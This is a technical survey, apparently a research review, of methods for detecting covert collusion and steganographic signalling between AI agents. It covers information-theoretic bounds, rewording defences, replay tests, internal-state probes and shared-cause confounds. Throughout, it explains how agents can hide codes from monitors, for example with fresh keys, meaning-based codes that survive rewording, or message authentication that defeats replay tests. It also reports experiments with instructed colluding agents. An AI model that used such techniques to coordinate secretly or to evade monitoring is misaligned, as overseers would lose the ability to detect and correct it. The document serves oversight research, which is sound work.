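Whether a monitor can detect a hidden code depends on which variables it records. Suppose innocent sellers choose at random between two harmless phrasings, and B's action, Y, always follows A's hidden instruction. The table compares a code that uses a new key toss each round with one that keeps each phrasing's meaning fixed.

| Monitor's records | Quantity | Fresh key every round | Same code every round |
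|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Difference from innocent messages | 0 | 0 |
| Messages and partner's actions | I(Z;Y) | 0 | 1 bit |
| Sender's payload and partner's actions | I(M;Y) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the fixed code, a monitor that has both messages and actions can find the full bit if it looks at the right feature of the message. With a fresh key, A's messages and B's prices are independent whatever feature the monitor tries, and the transfer entropy from A's messages to B's prices is 0 however much history it includes.

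The last row is different because it doesn't involve the message. If B acts on the payload, a monitor that sees both the payload and B's actions would need very little data to detect the dependence. Two independent fair coins, for example, match five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

B might combine the payload with private information, for example by cutting its price only when its costs are also low. If B's action is the exclusive-or of the payload and a private coin toss, I(M;Y) is 0 until the monitor conditions on that toss. A common driver, such as a demand forecast that both sellers read, can also create dependence, so the monitor has to condition on what B could legitimately have known.

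A company that runs both agents may have the sender's prompts and memory and could test the last row. A marketplace that hosts other companies' agents usually has only the messages and actions.

### Cachin's limit on reading messages

Encryption hides what a message contains, while steganography must also hide that it contains anything. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden of a prison as a statistician who reads every letter between two inmates and must decide whether the writer is hiding something. The security definition, which dates from a 1998 version of the paper, uses the divergence between innocent messages C and payload-carrying messages S:

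D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(z) log₂ [P_C(z) / P_S(z)]

The sum is over all possible messages z. The divergence is 0 exactly when the two kinds of message have the same distribution, in which case the code is perfectly secure.

The divergence limits every possible test. A monitor sorts messages into "flag" and "pass", and sorting can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. If the monitor never accuses the innocent, innocent messages always pass. Payload-carrying messages pass with some probability β, which is the rate at which the monitor misses them. The divergence after sorting is therefore log₂(1/β), and it can't exceed the original divergence, so

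β ≥ 2^(−D)

If a monitor never flags innocent messages, a divergence of 0.1 bits means that it misses at least 93% of payload-carrying messages. For example, suppose 6.7% of a sender's messages contain something no innocent agent would ever write, and the rest are exactly like an innocent agent's. The divergence is then 0.1 bits, and the monitor can flag only the 6.7%, so it misses the other 93.3%. Even if the monitor may flag 5% of innocent messages, Cachin's more general inequality limits it to catching about 17% of payload-carrying ones.

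The sender becomes easier to detect over many messages because the divergences of independent messages add up. At 0.1 bits each, 100 messages have a total divergence of 10 bits, which reduces the lower bound on the miss rate to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In the example, this is the probability that 100 messages contain no giveaway. Cachin also shows that, over a long run of independent messages, the best test's miss rate shrinks at essentially the fastest rate the divergence allows.

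The sender can respond by using the code rarely. If only one message in 100 carries a payload, the total divergence is at most 0.1 bits and the 93% bound applies to the whole record. If the divergence is exactly 0, no amount of data can reveal the code.

The divergence must cover the whole transcript, though, because messages that look innocent one at a time can form a suspicious sequence. Suppose an innocent agent chooses between two phrasings at random, independently for each of two messages, while a sender chooses one at random and uses it in both. The sender's messages then differ from the innocent agent's only in their joint distribution.

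### The missing reference distribution

The theory assumes that everyone knows what innocent messages look like. Cachin warns that its value depends on how accurate the model of those messages is. A one-time pad produces random bits, so it hides a message with perfect security if innocent messages are random bits too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

For language models, the reference distribution is a serious problem. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting it is circular, because someone must first pick out the innocent texts, which is the monitor's task. Ordinary reasoning also varies a lot between models. OpenAI's o3 sometimes used strange words in its chain of thought, and it isn't clear whether they were encoded reasoning or a harmless by-product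 of training.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for monitors that have only the outward record. It combines five signals:

- estimated mutual information between agents' outputs and outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs
- a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities
- shifts in word frequencies relative to innocent text
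- the timing of messages and actions
- the sequence and content of calls to software tools.

A classifier merges the signals into one score because a sender that disguises its wording may still reveal itself through timing or tool use. Runs known to be free of collusion set the alarm threshold. The identity test needs care because honest agents aren't always interchangeable. For example, a supplier with low costs will win more auctions than its rivals even without a hidden code. The numbers in the paper's result tables are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

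### What a perfect record of messages leaves open

A monitor that knew the reference distribution perfectly could still miss a hidden code. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can read its user's private files and delegates a routine task to an agent in the cloud. The monitor knows exactly how private records are distributed, how an honest assistant would write, and how the deployed assistant's messages are distributed, but it doesn't know which private record lay behind which message.

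Their simplest example is an assistant that routes incident reports. Each report belongs to one of 16 equally likely routes and contains one private bit that routing doesn't need. The assistant's message names the correct route and includes one free binary choice. An honest assistant makes that choice by coin toss, while a leaking assistant sets it equal to the private bit.

| | Honest assistant | Leaking assistant |
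|---|---|---|
| Reports routed correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Joint distribution of routes, messages and receiver's actions | identical | identical |
| Information in the message about the whole record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information in the message about the private bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A monitor that has every message, every action and the true route of every report still can't distinguish the two assistants. Collecting more reports doesn't help, because the quantities it can estimate are the same for both assistants.

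Pandey and colleagues prove that this is the general situation for a single round. Once the distributions of private states S and messages Z are fixed, the mutual information between them can be anything from 0 to a maximum

G = H(S) + H(Z) − (lowest possible joint entropy)

For example, if the private state is one fair bit and the assistant sends one of two messages with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the leak can be anywhere from 0 to 0.46 bits. The monitor can determine the size of the leak only if the private state or the message never varies. Checking that the assistant still does its job well doesn't remove this uncertainty. Even if the monitor fixes the distribution of messages separately for every route, it can determine the size of the leak only if, on each route, the message or the rest of the record has just one possible value.

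In these proofs, the receiver's actions add no information beyond the message because the receiver follows a fixed rule that uses only the message. This reasoning doesn't apply to a colluding partner with a secret key, whose actions also depend on the key.

In the routing example, a monitor with a trusted record of the private bit can correctly tell from one message whether the assistant is honest 75% of the time, up from 50% without the record. After ten reports, an honest assistant's coin tosses would match the private bit every time in only about one case in a thousand. But if the sender and partner scramble the bit with a fresh shared key, the message becomes independent of the bit, so the monitor finds nothing unusual even with the record and has to look for evidence in what the partner does.

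### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues avoid the need for a reference distribution by measuring how useful a message is to different readers. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't. The monitor sets both a task with known answers and measures how much the message improves each one's score:

I_rec = Receiver's best score with the message − its best score without it

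I_sen = Sentinel's best score with the message − its best score without it

steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing the gap by I_rec normalises it to a maximum of 1. If both agents must guess a payload encrypted with a one-time pad, the message raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100% but leaves the Sentinel's at 50%. The gap is then 50 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1, even though the messages are perfectly secure.

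The measure succeeds here because the monitor uses an agent that holds the key. If the agents have unlimited ability and are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, then I_rec is I(M;Z|K) and I_sen is I(M;Z). The gap, I_rec − I_sen, is then synergy minus redundancy, with the message and the key as the sources. Real agents have limited ability, so their scores measure only the information they can use.

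The models of the time had only early steganographic skills, so Anwar and colleagues planted codes and checked whether the gap responded. In the first test, the Receiver read a chain of thought in plain language, while the Sentinel read a copy with some of its words in cipher. With the same 14-billion-parameter model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. This suggests that the calculation works, but the researchers had themselves created the difference between the two readers.

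The second test is more informative. The researchers trained three models to track a series of coin flips. One model used plain words, one used two codewords and one used four.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain words | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | Plain words | 0.70 |
| Plain words | Plain words | 0.01 |

The Sentinel lacked two codewords in both the second and third rows, but the gaps were very different, so the number of unknown codewords is a poor guide to how much a Sentinel will understand. Giving the Sentinel more time to reason about the text reduced the gap because it worked out the codewords more often.

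In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The tone helped predict the loan decision, but an untrained model could use it just as well, so there was no positive gap. This makes sense because anyone can read the tone.

### Where the gap fails

The gap depends heavily on the choice of Sentinel. A weak Sentinel may miss openly stated information, which produces a false alarm. It may also gain more than the Receiver from an ordinary explanation, which makes the gap negative. In the cipher test, a 3-billion-parameter Sentinel produced negative gaps when few words were in cipher. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the most capable ones. A Receiver that suspects a test can hide the gap by deliberately performing badly.

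The choice of task matters just as much. When the researchers put the words of a mathematical solution in cipher but left its numbers readable, the gap was near 0 when the task was to predict the answer and large when the task was to detect remarks about being tested. They also prove that, for any finite list of tasks, some payload produces no gap on any listed task but does on another task.

A payload can escape detection even when the monitor has chosen the right task. Suppose A sends B the exclusive-or of a price instruction and tomorrow's demand report, which is equally likely to be high or low. Until the report comes out, B knows nothing about the instruction, even if it decodes the message perfectly. The gap is 0 if the test omits the report and positive if the test includes it. This is again synergy, between the payload and an event that the monitor left out. An agent's belief about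 whether it is being tested could play the same role as the report.

A positive gap also doesn't show that anyone used the code. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* notes that the gap measures what a reader can extract when asked, which may differ from what a partner does in its own work. The paper replays edited messages to measure the partner's response directly.

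### Why rewording isn't enough

A common defence is to have another model reword every message before it reaches the partner. An ideal rewording keeps the meaning, G, and picks new words without regard to the payload. The information a partner with the key can get from the original message has two parts:

I(M;Z|K) = I(M;G|K) + I(M;Z|G,K)

A message can carry hidden information in its meaning and in its phrasing, and rewording removes only the information in the phrasing. If a sender can choose among eight equally suitable remarks with different meanings, the choice can carry up to 3 bits that no faithful rewording can remove. Motwani and colleagues derived a similar limit, based on the entropy of the meanings.

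Anwar and colleagues tested this by training models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. They used two codes carried by formatting, two by wording and two by meaning. Nationality determined the loan decision, so a decoder that could read the code predicted the decision perfectly, while one that couldn't was right at most about 70% of the time. The table gives the decoder's accuracy after a light rewording and after an aggressive one meant to disrupt every possible code.

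| What carried the code | Original | Light rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The light version left most codes readable. The aggressive version broke the formatting and wording codes but also damaged honest content in about 16% of the summaries it reworded. In one summary, it relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure. The researchers had planted all six codes, and codes that emerge in ordinary training may be less robust.

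This matters for a test that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning. The test trains one copy of a model on original chains of thought and another on reworded ones, then compares their performance. Equal performance could mean there was no code, or that the code survived the rewording. Worse performance after rewording could mean the code was important, or that the rewording damaged the reasoning. The steganographic gap was easier to interpret in the loan experiment, where it was still 0.30 and 0.42 for the two meaning-based codes after the aggressive rewording, compared with 0.28 and 0.48 before.

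Restricting what an agent can say works better than rewording its messages. Pandey and colleagues replaced each free-text message with one of 17 fixed strings, 16 for the routes and one for rejected messages, which limits a message to about 4.1 bits. They also prove a tighter limit for a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route. If a fraction ε of messages have the wrong string, a message reveals at most 2ε bits about the private bit once the route is known. In their experiment with a small language model, 1.4% of messages had the wrong string, so the limit was about 0.03 bits per message.

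This limit applies to every possible code, including one with a secret key, because a sender can leak more only by making more routing mistakes. It doesn't cover signals outside the message, such as its timing, and it works only where the receiver can do its job without free text.

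## Do edited replays and internal states reveal more than passive records?

Edited replays can reveal hidden codes that cannot be detected from a passive record of messages and actions. Internal states also contain information missing from such a record, but it is harder to tell whether a pattern in them comes from coordination or from something else the agents had in common.

The one-time pad shows why a replay helps. A passive monitor finds no dependence between A's messages, Z, and B's prices, Y. But B needs its copy of the key, K, and unless B learned the key in training, it must be somewhere in B's prompt. An overseer who has logged that prompt can run B again from the same point, change only A's message, and see whether B's price changes. The key stays fixed during the replay, so the overseer in effect measures I(Z;Y|K), which is 1 bit. The overseer doesn't need to know which part of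 the prompt is the key.

### The partner-outsider test

A change in B's price isn't suspicious by itself, because an honest seller may also respond to what a message says. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Kevin Denamganaï, October 2026) deals with this in two ways. The monitor rewords A's message but keeps its meaning, so a seller who responds only to the meaning has no reason to act differently. The monitor also repeats the replay with an outsider in B's place, a fresh copy of B's model that has B's role and the full public history but not B's private instructions, private channel or notes.

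The test measures the distance between two sets of actions by total variation, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

For each listener, the monitor averages this distance over many turns:

PL(listener) = average of TV(actions after the original message, actions after the reworded message)

The score is the difference between the two listeners:

score = PL(partner) − PL(outsider)

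If the partner holds its price in 90% of replays with the original message and 20% with the reworded one, its distance is 0.7. If the outsider holds its price in 60% and 55% of replays, respectively, its distance is 0.05, and the score is the difference, 0.65. Positive listening means that a message changes how another agent behaves, and this score applies that idea to the message's wording alone.

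Each listener gives only five replies per version of the message, so some of the distance is noise. A seller that chose between two prices by tossing a fair coin would show an average distance of about 0.25 even if the message had not changed. A partner that acts more randomly than the outsider could get a positive score for that reason alone. To correct for this, Denamganaï ran each listener twice on the unchanged message and subtracted the distance between those two sets of replies. Total variation also suits small samples better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if an action occurs after one version and never after the other.

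### A market with a one-letter code

Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated auction with three sellers and three buyers, all played by the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each market lasted ten hours. Sellers could post one message per hour, which the other sellers read the next hour. In the markets with a code, seller B had private instructions to read a message from seller A starting with S as "hold your ask" and one starting with L as "lower it".

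A script generated A's messages by choosing from short remarks about the market. Each remark had an S version and an L version with the same meaning, so the letter was unrelated to what the message said.

There were five kinds of market, with ten of each. In the fifth, A also stated an intention in plain words, which agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others. The table gives the score for each, based on 40 replayed hours per row. The last column gives the number of markets flagged by Claude Haiku 5.5, a language-model monitor that read every seller's messages.

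| Market | Score | 95% interval | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention contradicts | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | same markets as above |

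The scores clearly separate the markets with a code from the rest, and the difference came from the partner's actions. In an earlier analysis of the markets with only a code, rewording the messages moved the partner's actions by a distance of 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000. If the original and reworded messages are equally likely, a distance of 0.615 means that the partner's action carries at least 0.29 bits of information about which message it received.

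The monitor did badly. Of all the markets, it flagged those with only a code least often, and it never named A and B as the colluding pair. When it read only A's messages, it answered "no" in all 50 markets, including those where A announced its intentions. Its alarms in markets where the sellers had no instruction to collude may not all be mistakes, because those sellers talked openly about price floors, which is close to price-fixing.

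Scores near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored all messages. Denamganaï checked this in the markets where A stated an intention, by replacing A's message with others that differed in meaning. The outsider reacted only slightly, by 0.05 on the same scale. It had little room to show a reaction, because it raised its price in 89% of replays with unchanged messages. This is probably not a serious problem, because comparing each reply with the listener's own usual price, instead of with B's previous price, gave similar scores and a somewhat larger reaction of 0.14.

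The more important gap is the lack of a comparison with passive monitoring. In a calibration run, B followed the letter in 35 of 36 hours, so a monitor that compared the first letters of A's messages with B's next price moves would have found about 0.8 bits of mutual information without replaying anything. The replay's advantage in this market is that nobody has to think of checking first letters. Theory implies a larger advantage when agents use a code with a fresh key each round, but this has not been tested.

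### What the test misses

If two agents' code depends on the meaning of their messages, an ideal rewording leaves it intact, and Denamganaï shows that the score is then exactly 0, whatever the pair does. The monitor could replace the message with one that has a different meaning, but honest listeners would react to that too.

If sellers collude only through a joint reward, the test cannot detect the collusion. The markets with a joint reward and neutral messages scored −0.01.

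The colluders in the experiment didn't know about the test or adapt to it. Agents that expect edited messages could authenticate the real ones, which Denamganaï says would defeat the test. The replay also edits only the latest message, so it would miss a code spread over several messages.

**Conventions learned in training.** Because the outsider runs on the same model as the partner, it shares any convention the model learned in training and reacts in the same way, which lowers the score. This is a realistic concern, since Q-learning agents from independent training runs have developed codes similar enough to collude with each other. Using another company's model for the outsider might avoid the problem, but that outsider would also behave differently for reasons unrelated to any code.

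To run the replay, the overseer must have B's complete prompts. In this experiment, B's own notes mentioned the code in all 40 sampled turns, so anyone who read the notes would have found it without the replay. The replay is therefore most useful when the key looks like ordinary data, or when there are too many prompts to read.

### Finding the weakest cut between hidden states

The hidden states of a neural network are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Two agents' hidden states may depend on each other even if their actions don't show it. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) propose finding coalitions by measuring the mutual information between every pair of agents' hidden states. The method uses these values as the strengths of the links in a graph of the agents, then cuts the graph in two where the links are weakest.

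Take four agents, A, B, C and D. A and B share 0.5 bits, C and D share 0.5 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1 bits. For any split into two sides, S and T, the method adds up the information that crosses between them and divides it by the total links on each side:

normalised cut = crossing/links(S) + crossing/links(T)

Here links(S) is the total of each agent's links, summed over the agents in S and including links to other members of S. Each agent in the example has 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 bits of links, so a side with two agents has 1.4 bits.

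| Split | Information crossing (bits) | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| A and B / C and D | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| A and C / B and D, or A and D / B and C | 1.2 | 1.71 |
| Any one agent / the other three | 0.7 | 1.33 |

The lowest value correctly separates A and B from C and D. Without the division, the method would tend to cut off any single agent with weak links, whether or not the rest form a group.

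Four agents can be split into two groups in seven ways, 12 agents in 2,047 ways, and 100 agents in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Berg and colleagues therefore use a standard approximation from graph theory, which gives each agent a positive or negative number and splits the group by sign. In the example, A and B get one sign and C and D get the other. The monitor can then split each side again to look for smaller groups.

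Some cut is always the weakest, even if there are no coalitions, so the monitor also divides the average link within the two sides by the average link across them. This ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the example. A ratio near 1 means the split should be ignored.

### Twelve agents in three groups

Berg and colleagues tested the method on 12 reinforcement learners in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. Each agent was a small network with 32 hidden units that chose one of four actions. Its inputs were its own identity, a random target shared by its group, and another shared by its pair. An agent's reward was higher when more of its group chose the same action, with a bonus for matching its partner.

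After 20,000 rounds of training, the first cut separated one complete group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. In another experiment, two agents swapped groups partway through training. Rewards soon returned to their old level, but the graph changed, and cutting it recovered the new groups in all five runs.

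The control experiment tested agents that behaved alike without any contact. Berg and colleagues trained 12 agents separately, each to copy a fixed rule assigned to its group. Given the same input, agents in the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. A standard clustering method applied to their actions recovered the three groups perfectly, which would be a false alarm for a monitor looking for coordination. To measure the hidden states, the researchers gave each agent its own random input. The ratio of links within the two sides of the cut to links across it was 1.01, and the cut did not isolate any group.

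This control is weaker than it looks, because agents with no contact and separate random inputs must have independent hidden states, whatever they have learned. Measured the same way, agents that had trained together would also have given a ratio near 1. When the researchers gave the control agents the same inputs, the graph showed clear groups even though the agents still had no contact.

In the main experiment, the members of each group received the same targets as inputs. Even an untrained network would pass some of that information on to its hidden units, so the graph may only have shown which agents received the same target. The same applies to the swap, because moving an agent to another group presumably also gave it that group's target. Running the method on untrained agents would show how much of the structure comes from the inputs, but Berg and colleagues don't report such a test.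 Their results show that the method can find groups that share information, but they are weak evidence that it can distinguish coordination from a common driver.

The language-model experiment used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. The researchers gave it short texts about four people and treated its hidden states at the four names as if they belonged to four agents. When the text described two teams, the cut recovered the teams in all five repetitions. When it described one team of four, the cut matched the same split only once. The ratios were 1.09 for two teams and 1.00 for one. Both are so close to 1 partly because sorting 200 values into eight bins adds an estimation bias of about 0.18 bits to every pair, linked or not. When a text named two teams but described people working across them, the cut followed the team names. The experiment provides evidence about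 how a model represents a story, but little about how several models behave together.

A graph of pairs also cannot show synergy, so three agents whose hidden states followed the exclusive-or rule would have no links. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using the method to select groups for closer inspection, not to detect collusion on its own.

### Trained probes on NARCBench

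Another way to use internal states is to learn from examples what collusion looks like. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, by Rose, Cullen and colleagues, does this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The paper also introduces NARCBench, a benchmark with three sets of tasks:

- *Core* has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a choice between two options. In the collusion runs, two members have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel in which to plan.
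- *Transfer* has six kinds of task with a different structure, such as slipping a security flaw through code review or promoting a stock.
- *Stego* is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through table talk, using a code that the pair invents before each game.

The probe, trained on Core runs, scores how closely each agent's activations resemble a colluder's. Rose and colleagues compare five ways of scoring the whole group. The simplest takes the highest agent score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 1.95 − 0.25 = 1.7. A third measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the probe.

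AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the five methods, AUROC was at least 0.98 on Core scenarios from subject areas left out of training. On Transfer it ranged from 0.64 to 0.87 across four open-weight models, and on Stego from 0.71 to 1.00.

At least one method reached 0.99 on Stego for every model, but it wasn't always the same one, so someone monitoring the agents would not know in advance which to trust. For GPT-OSS-20B, the method based on similar activations reached 0.99, while the one based on the difference between high and low scores got 0.40, which is worse than chance.

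A method can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. On Transfer with Llama-3.1-70B, the best method detected only 38% of collusion runs when false positives were limited to 1%. Detection was also harder in larger groups. With eight agents instead of four, and still two colluders, the average AUROC for Qwen3-32B fell from about 0.78 to 0.55 on Transfer, though it remained almost perfect on Stego.

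The probes did worse on agents that nobody had told to collude. In one test, two agents had to check each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough information to do so properly. At least one agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Only two of those rounds contained any stated reasoning about colluding, so a monitor would have found little in the text. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. That result is hard to interpret because Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just shown poor judgement. Probes trained on instructed colluders may also be partly detecting the instruction.

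Language models that read the blackjack table talk gave very different results depending on what they knew:

| What Claude Sonnet 5 received | Collusion games caught | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look for anything suspicious | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Description of the card-counting threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| That description, with blackjack examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
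| Examples from Core | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, which also learned only from Core, and the probes clearly did better. But the third row shows that the text was readable enough for a strong model that knew what to look for, so these codes were far from perfectly secure.

### J-PACT, a method without labelled examples

Probes need labelled examples of collusion, which are hard to get for tactics nobody has anticipated. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) proposes J-PACT, a method that doesn't need labelled examples. It uses the Jacobian lens, a technique from Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that translates a model's internal state into words the model is disposed to say. J-PACT looks for words that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group.

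For each agent, the method calculates what share of the internal state goes to each word. To score a pair on a word, it takes the geometric mean of the two agents' shares, then subtracts the average geometric mean for every pairing of one member with an outsider. Negative results count as 0. Suppose "mislead" has a 10% share in agents A and B and none in C and D. The pair A and B then scores 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for that word. If all four agents have a 10% share, the pair scores 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. The method averages each pair's scores over words, layers and turns, and uses the highest average as the run's score.

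The subtraction removes anything that all the agents have in common, such as the prompt or the conversation, even if the monitor has no record of it, but not something that only two honest agents share. J-PACT therefore assumes that all the agents run on the same model and that honest agents have the same role.

Molinari and Bettineschi compared J-PACT with the NARCBench probes on four models. The table gives the average AUROC.

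| Tasks | Trained probes | J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Core (committee votes) | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Transfer (other tasks) | 0.729 | 0.519 |
| Stego (blackjack) | 0.999 | 0.991 |

J-PACT did nearly as well as the probes on blackjack but did not work on Transfer. Agents in the Transfer tasks have different roles, such as developer and reviewer, which violates the method's assumption. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent on Transfer, and it improves with more data. On Core, its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three.

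When J-PACT flagged a run on Core, the pair it ranked highest was either the two colluders or the two honest agents 99% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It can't identify which of the two pairs is colluding, because it can only compare each pair with the other.

Molinari and Bettineschi also looked at which words appeared in the colluders' internal states. Just before they replied, 86% of colluders on Core had a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the strongest readings, compared with 33% of the same agents under honest instructions. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the researchers chose the words from those colluders' states.

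A more convincing experiment changed the internal states directly, much as a replay changes a message. In the blackjack game, the researchers swapped the strengths of "hot" and "negative", the labels for a high and a low count, inside the receiving agent. The share of negative hands that it read as hot rose from 2% to 57%. Swapping random pairs of words left the share at 2% or less. This is good evidence that the agent was using those internal states to decode the signal, which no passive measurement could establish. However, a monitor facing an unknown code would not know which two concepts to swap, as the researchers did.

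### Who has the access

The four approaches need very different kinds of access.

| Approach | Records | What else the monitor needs | Labelled collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-outsider test | Messages and the partner's full prompts | Ability to run the partner's model on edited prompts | No |
| Hidden-state graph | All agents' hidden states over many comparable rounds | A way to rule out shared inputs | No |
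| NARCBench probes | All agents' activations | Training runs on the same model | Yes |
| J-PACT | All agents' activations, preferably over several turns | One model and one role for all agents, and a Jacobian lens for that model | No |

The partner-outsider test is the only one that works without internal states, but it requires a lot of computation. Denamganaï's version used 46 model replies for each turn examined, including the control for meaning. Probes require little computation once trained, but they need the model's activations. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, developers have these for their own models, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model.

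This makes internal monitoring practical for a company that runs a whole group of agents. It is much less practical in an open market, where sellers A and B may belong to different companies and run on different providers' models, so nobody has both sets of activations. The company that runs B could still do the partner-outsider test alone, because A's messages are already in B's prompts.

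## How can collusion be told from honest teamwork and shared causes?

A monitor can tell collusion from honest teamwork and shared causes only by comparing the suspects with agents that have the same things in common but don't collude. A measure of dependence isn't enough on its own. Jo, Garg and Raghavan prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that some hidden common cause can account for any pattern of agreement among agents' yes-or-no choices. For example, if two sellers each choose between two prices, a cause with four possible values, one for each combination of prices, can always account for their joint choices, so those choices alone never rule out an innocent explanation.

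### Five innocent causes

The table lists the most likely innocent causes and a comparison that would expose each.

| Cause | Comparison | Result if this cause explains the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Same underlying model | Pair agents on that model from separate runs with the same inputs | Dependence remains, and falls when one agent uses another model |
| Same prompt or data | Pair agents from separate runs, with the same prompts and then with different ones | Dependence remains with the same prompts and falls with different ones |
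| Public history | Replace one agent with an outsider who sees the same history | The outsider reacts in the same way |
| Common reward | Pair agents that trained separately for that reward | Dependence remains |
| Assigned teamwork | Measure honest teams with the same roles and channels | Honest teams score as high |

Comparisons across runs must keep the shared inputs the same. For example, the two sellers who each follow a public demand forecast share 0.53 bits, although neither watches the other. If the monitor pairs seller A with seller B from another run that had the same forecasts, the score is still 0.53 bits, which points to the forecast as the cause. If the other run had different forecasts, the score drops to 0, and the original pair wrongly looks suspicious.

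Running on the same model can create strong dependence. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked small language models to choose between a true and a false answer. Separate runs of one model had no contact, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.68. With a correlation of ρ, N agents are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so ten copies were worth about 1.4. Between different models, the correlation was still 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Switching one agent to another company's model therefore removes only part of what the agents have in common.

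Some of this correlation arises because the same questions are hard for every model. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in results from 72 models, much of the excess agreement disappeared. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the difficulty estimates included the models' shared behaviour, so the models no longer looked related. A monitor that estimated normal behaviour from the agents it was checking would also treat their collusion as normal, so its baseline should come from other agents.

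Agents can learn a collusive convention in training and carry it into every run, so dependence that remains across separate runs doesn't rule out collusion.

### Look-alikes in committee votes

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) shows how much a monitor's apparent success depends on the comparison used. Committees of three to eight agents discussed two options in public for four rounds and then voted. The evidence favoured one option, and the colluders had secret instructions to push the other, called the target. When there were two or more colluders, they also had a private channel.

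The researchers added several kinds of honest agents that resemble colluders in some way.

| Agents | What they received | Runs | Runs in which all of them voted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders | Secret instructions and a private channel | 1,000 | 41% |
| Honest private channel | Instructions to check the evidence together, and the same kind of channel | 600 | 2% |
| Refused instruction | The colluders' instructions, plus a note that they have decided not to take part | 300 | 4% |
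| Open preference | A reason to prefer the target, which they should disclose | 150 | 1% |
| Open cost pressure | A public message from the chair favouring the target | 150 | not reported |

Another 700 runs had ordinary committees with no extra instructions.

The controls greatly changed the results. The table gives AUROC scores. The researchers rebuilt AcMAS for this test. It is a published detector that looks for agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents.

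| Monitor | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reading the discussion | 0.97 after the vote | 0.67 before the vote |
| AcMAS | 0.93 against ordinary agents | 0.57 against refusers |
| Message length, message count, speaking position and committee size | 0.88 against ordinary agents | 0.54 against refusers |
| The study's best probe | 1.00 against refusers | 0.61 against refusers, with the instructions removed |

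A rule that checked only for votes for the target scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. The NARCBench probe method was almost perfect on its own committee tasks but scored 0.46 against agents that refused the instruction. These monitors had mostly learned to detect which agents had received the instruction, rather than which had decided to follow it.

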